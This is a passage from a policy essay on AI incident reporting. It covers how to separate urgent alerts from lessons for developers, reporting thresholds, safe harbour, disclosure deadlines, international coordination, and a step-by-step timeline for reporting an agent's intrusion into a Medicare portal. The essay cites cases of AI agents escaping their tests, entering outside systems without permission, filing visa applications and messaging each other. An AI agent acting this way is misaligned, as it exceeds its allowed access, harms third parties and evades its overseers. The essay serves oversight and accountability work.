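Alerts and reports meant for learning should be handled differently, because an alert has to name the victim and arrive within hours, while a report for other developers can take weeks and should usually leave names out. An office that handled both in the same way would either delay alerts until someone had checked the analysis or send out unchecked analysis.

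The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point, then sends each to the right agency. A similar center for AI incidents could have one phone number and one form, with separate staff for urgent warnings and for analysis.

### Wide or narrow thresholds

Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI were similar, ten harmful incidents could come with 3,000 near misses, and officials might overlook the important ones. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports only of high-consequence events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and keep near-miss reporting voluntary.

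Companies can exploit the wording of a narrow rule. Some American data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A reporting threshold based on what the agent did might work better than one based on harm. For example, a developer could be required to report whenever its agent entered someone else's system without permission. That rule would cover the Medicare intrusion, the Hugging Face breach and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, and nobody would have to estimate the damage first. It would miss the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other on an internal service, and perhaps the posts on the German wiki, which was open to the public. Those cases would still need a near-miss rule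 or a voluntary channel.

Officials would also have to decide whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, a question raised in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's model, for instance, submitted 20 visa applications. One report listing all 20 would be enough for an investigator, but anyone calculating a failure rate would also need the number of test runs.

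### Safe harbour or accountability to victims

Fear of lawsuits discourages some reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from legal discovery. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid out the approach behind SB 53, pointed to the limited immunity that aviation offers, but the law gives companies no such immunity.

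Victims can fairly object that they already have few legal options. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. If a safe harbour also blocked ordinary claims for damages, a company whose agent broke into a hospital's records could avoid compensating the hospital by reporting the incident.

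The best compromise is probably to protect the report but not the facts in it, as Congress did for cyber incidents. The developer should lose that protection if it reports late, misleads officials or fails to warn the victim. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly combines a safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Some corporate lawyers would still object, but a safe harbour without conditions would reward companies that reported only what they expected others to discover.

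### Publishing a weakness

Software companies usually wait until they have fixed an exploitable weakness before publicising it. Wei and Heim explain that this works less well for AI because a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and developers often can't remove it with a patch. If publication had to wait for a complete fix, it might never happen.

A fixed deadline would prevent companies from delaying publication indefinitely. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI rule could set the same limit and allow extensions only if an outside body agreed. The public version could leave out the technical details needed to exploit the flaw.

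### What an international body could do

The UN's advisers on AI called for a global incident reporting system in 2023. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a narrower version, a global database of significant AI incidents in finance. Starting with finance is practical because financial regulators already work together across borders. But the same agent could get into both a bank and a hospital, and the database would record only what happened at the bank.

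Nuclear power suggests building national reporting systems before an international one. Countries generally need a national system before they can join the IAEA's exchange of lessons from power plants. The national systems filter out local problems and send on what others can use. Few countries have anything comparable for AI. Even in Britain, a parliamentary committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps.

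An international body could start by keeping a list of emergency contacts, forwarding alerts and collecting anonymised lessons. It could also ask a government to check a report from another source, as WHO does. None of this would require it to hold raw logs or model details, so governments would have less reason to worry about leaks. Alerts shouldn't have to wait for national reporting systems, because a country can name a contact long before it passes an AI law.

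### The Medicare report, step by step

Suppose a system of this kind had existed when OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion, and that OpenAI found it on 15 August 2026. The deadlines below are illustrative, but the nuclear, aviation and disease rules suggest they are realistic.

| Step | Deadline | Sender and recipient | Contents | Legal power missing today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 16 August, 24 hours after discovery | OpenAI to the Australian Signals Directorate's emergency contact, with a copy to a US incident centre | The website, the date of access, the pages and files reached, the network addresses used, and a person to call | A clear duty on a US developer to warn an affected foreign government |
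| Confidential technical report | 30 August, 15 days after discovery | OpenAI to the incident centre, which passes on what Australia needs | Logs, the model version, the agent's task and tools, the safeguards in place, and who knew what and when | A federal duty to report, legal protection for the report, and an agreement to share it with Australia |
| Independent inquiry | Preliminary findings by 14 September, final report by 15 August 2027 | An investigation board to the public, after OpenAI and Australia have commented | The causes, including management failures, and recommendations | Power to demand records, question staff and stop the company deleting evidence |
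| Anonymised lesson | 6 September, a week after the technical report | The incident centre to other developers, evaluators and governments | How the agent got out of its test, and what to search for in old logs | Authority to share the lesson despite claims of trade secrecy, and a duty on developers to search and reply |

The first alert could be very short. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that individual patient or client records were accessed. Australia would have wanted to know this as soon as OpenAI did, but OpenAI shouldn't have delayed the alert until it was sure that no records were accessed.

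The incident centre would ideally be part of NIST, which doesn't regulate AI companies. NIST could play the role that NASA plays in aviation incident reporting, although developers might still worry that it works closely with the NSA. A separate agency would be more independent but would take longer to set up.

The investigation board shouldn't belong to the incident centre, because it might have to criticise the centre for mishandling an alert. Australia would appoint a representative, as a country can when one of its airlines crashes abroad. Australian officials could then question OpenAI's account without running their own inquiry in California. OpenAI could ask the board to remove trade secrets from the published report, but the board would decide.

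Under this timetable, OpenAI's competitors would have received the lesson four days before Australia received the actual email, and could have searched their own records in early September. The lesson might not have stayed anonymous for long, but that would not have justified delaying the search.

In September 2026 the Australian government was consulting on national standards that could require AI companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026). Australia could enforce such a rule against a company that sells its products there. Enforcing it against a developer with no Australian business would be much harder, so smaller countries would still depend on the developer's home government.

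A serious weakness of this design is that every deadline runs from the day OpenAI found the intrusion, 58 days after the agent entered the website. A further rule could require developers to check the outgoing traffic from each test within a week. The check on this test would have been due by 25 June, more than two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Software would have to do most of the checking, and it would miss some cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users and victims would therefore need a way to contact the incident centre too.

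Outside auditors could check a random sample of test logs to catch companies that found an incident and did not report it. In the sharing game, if audits raised the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, the fine needed to deter withholding would fall from just over 15 units to just over 5.
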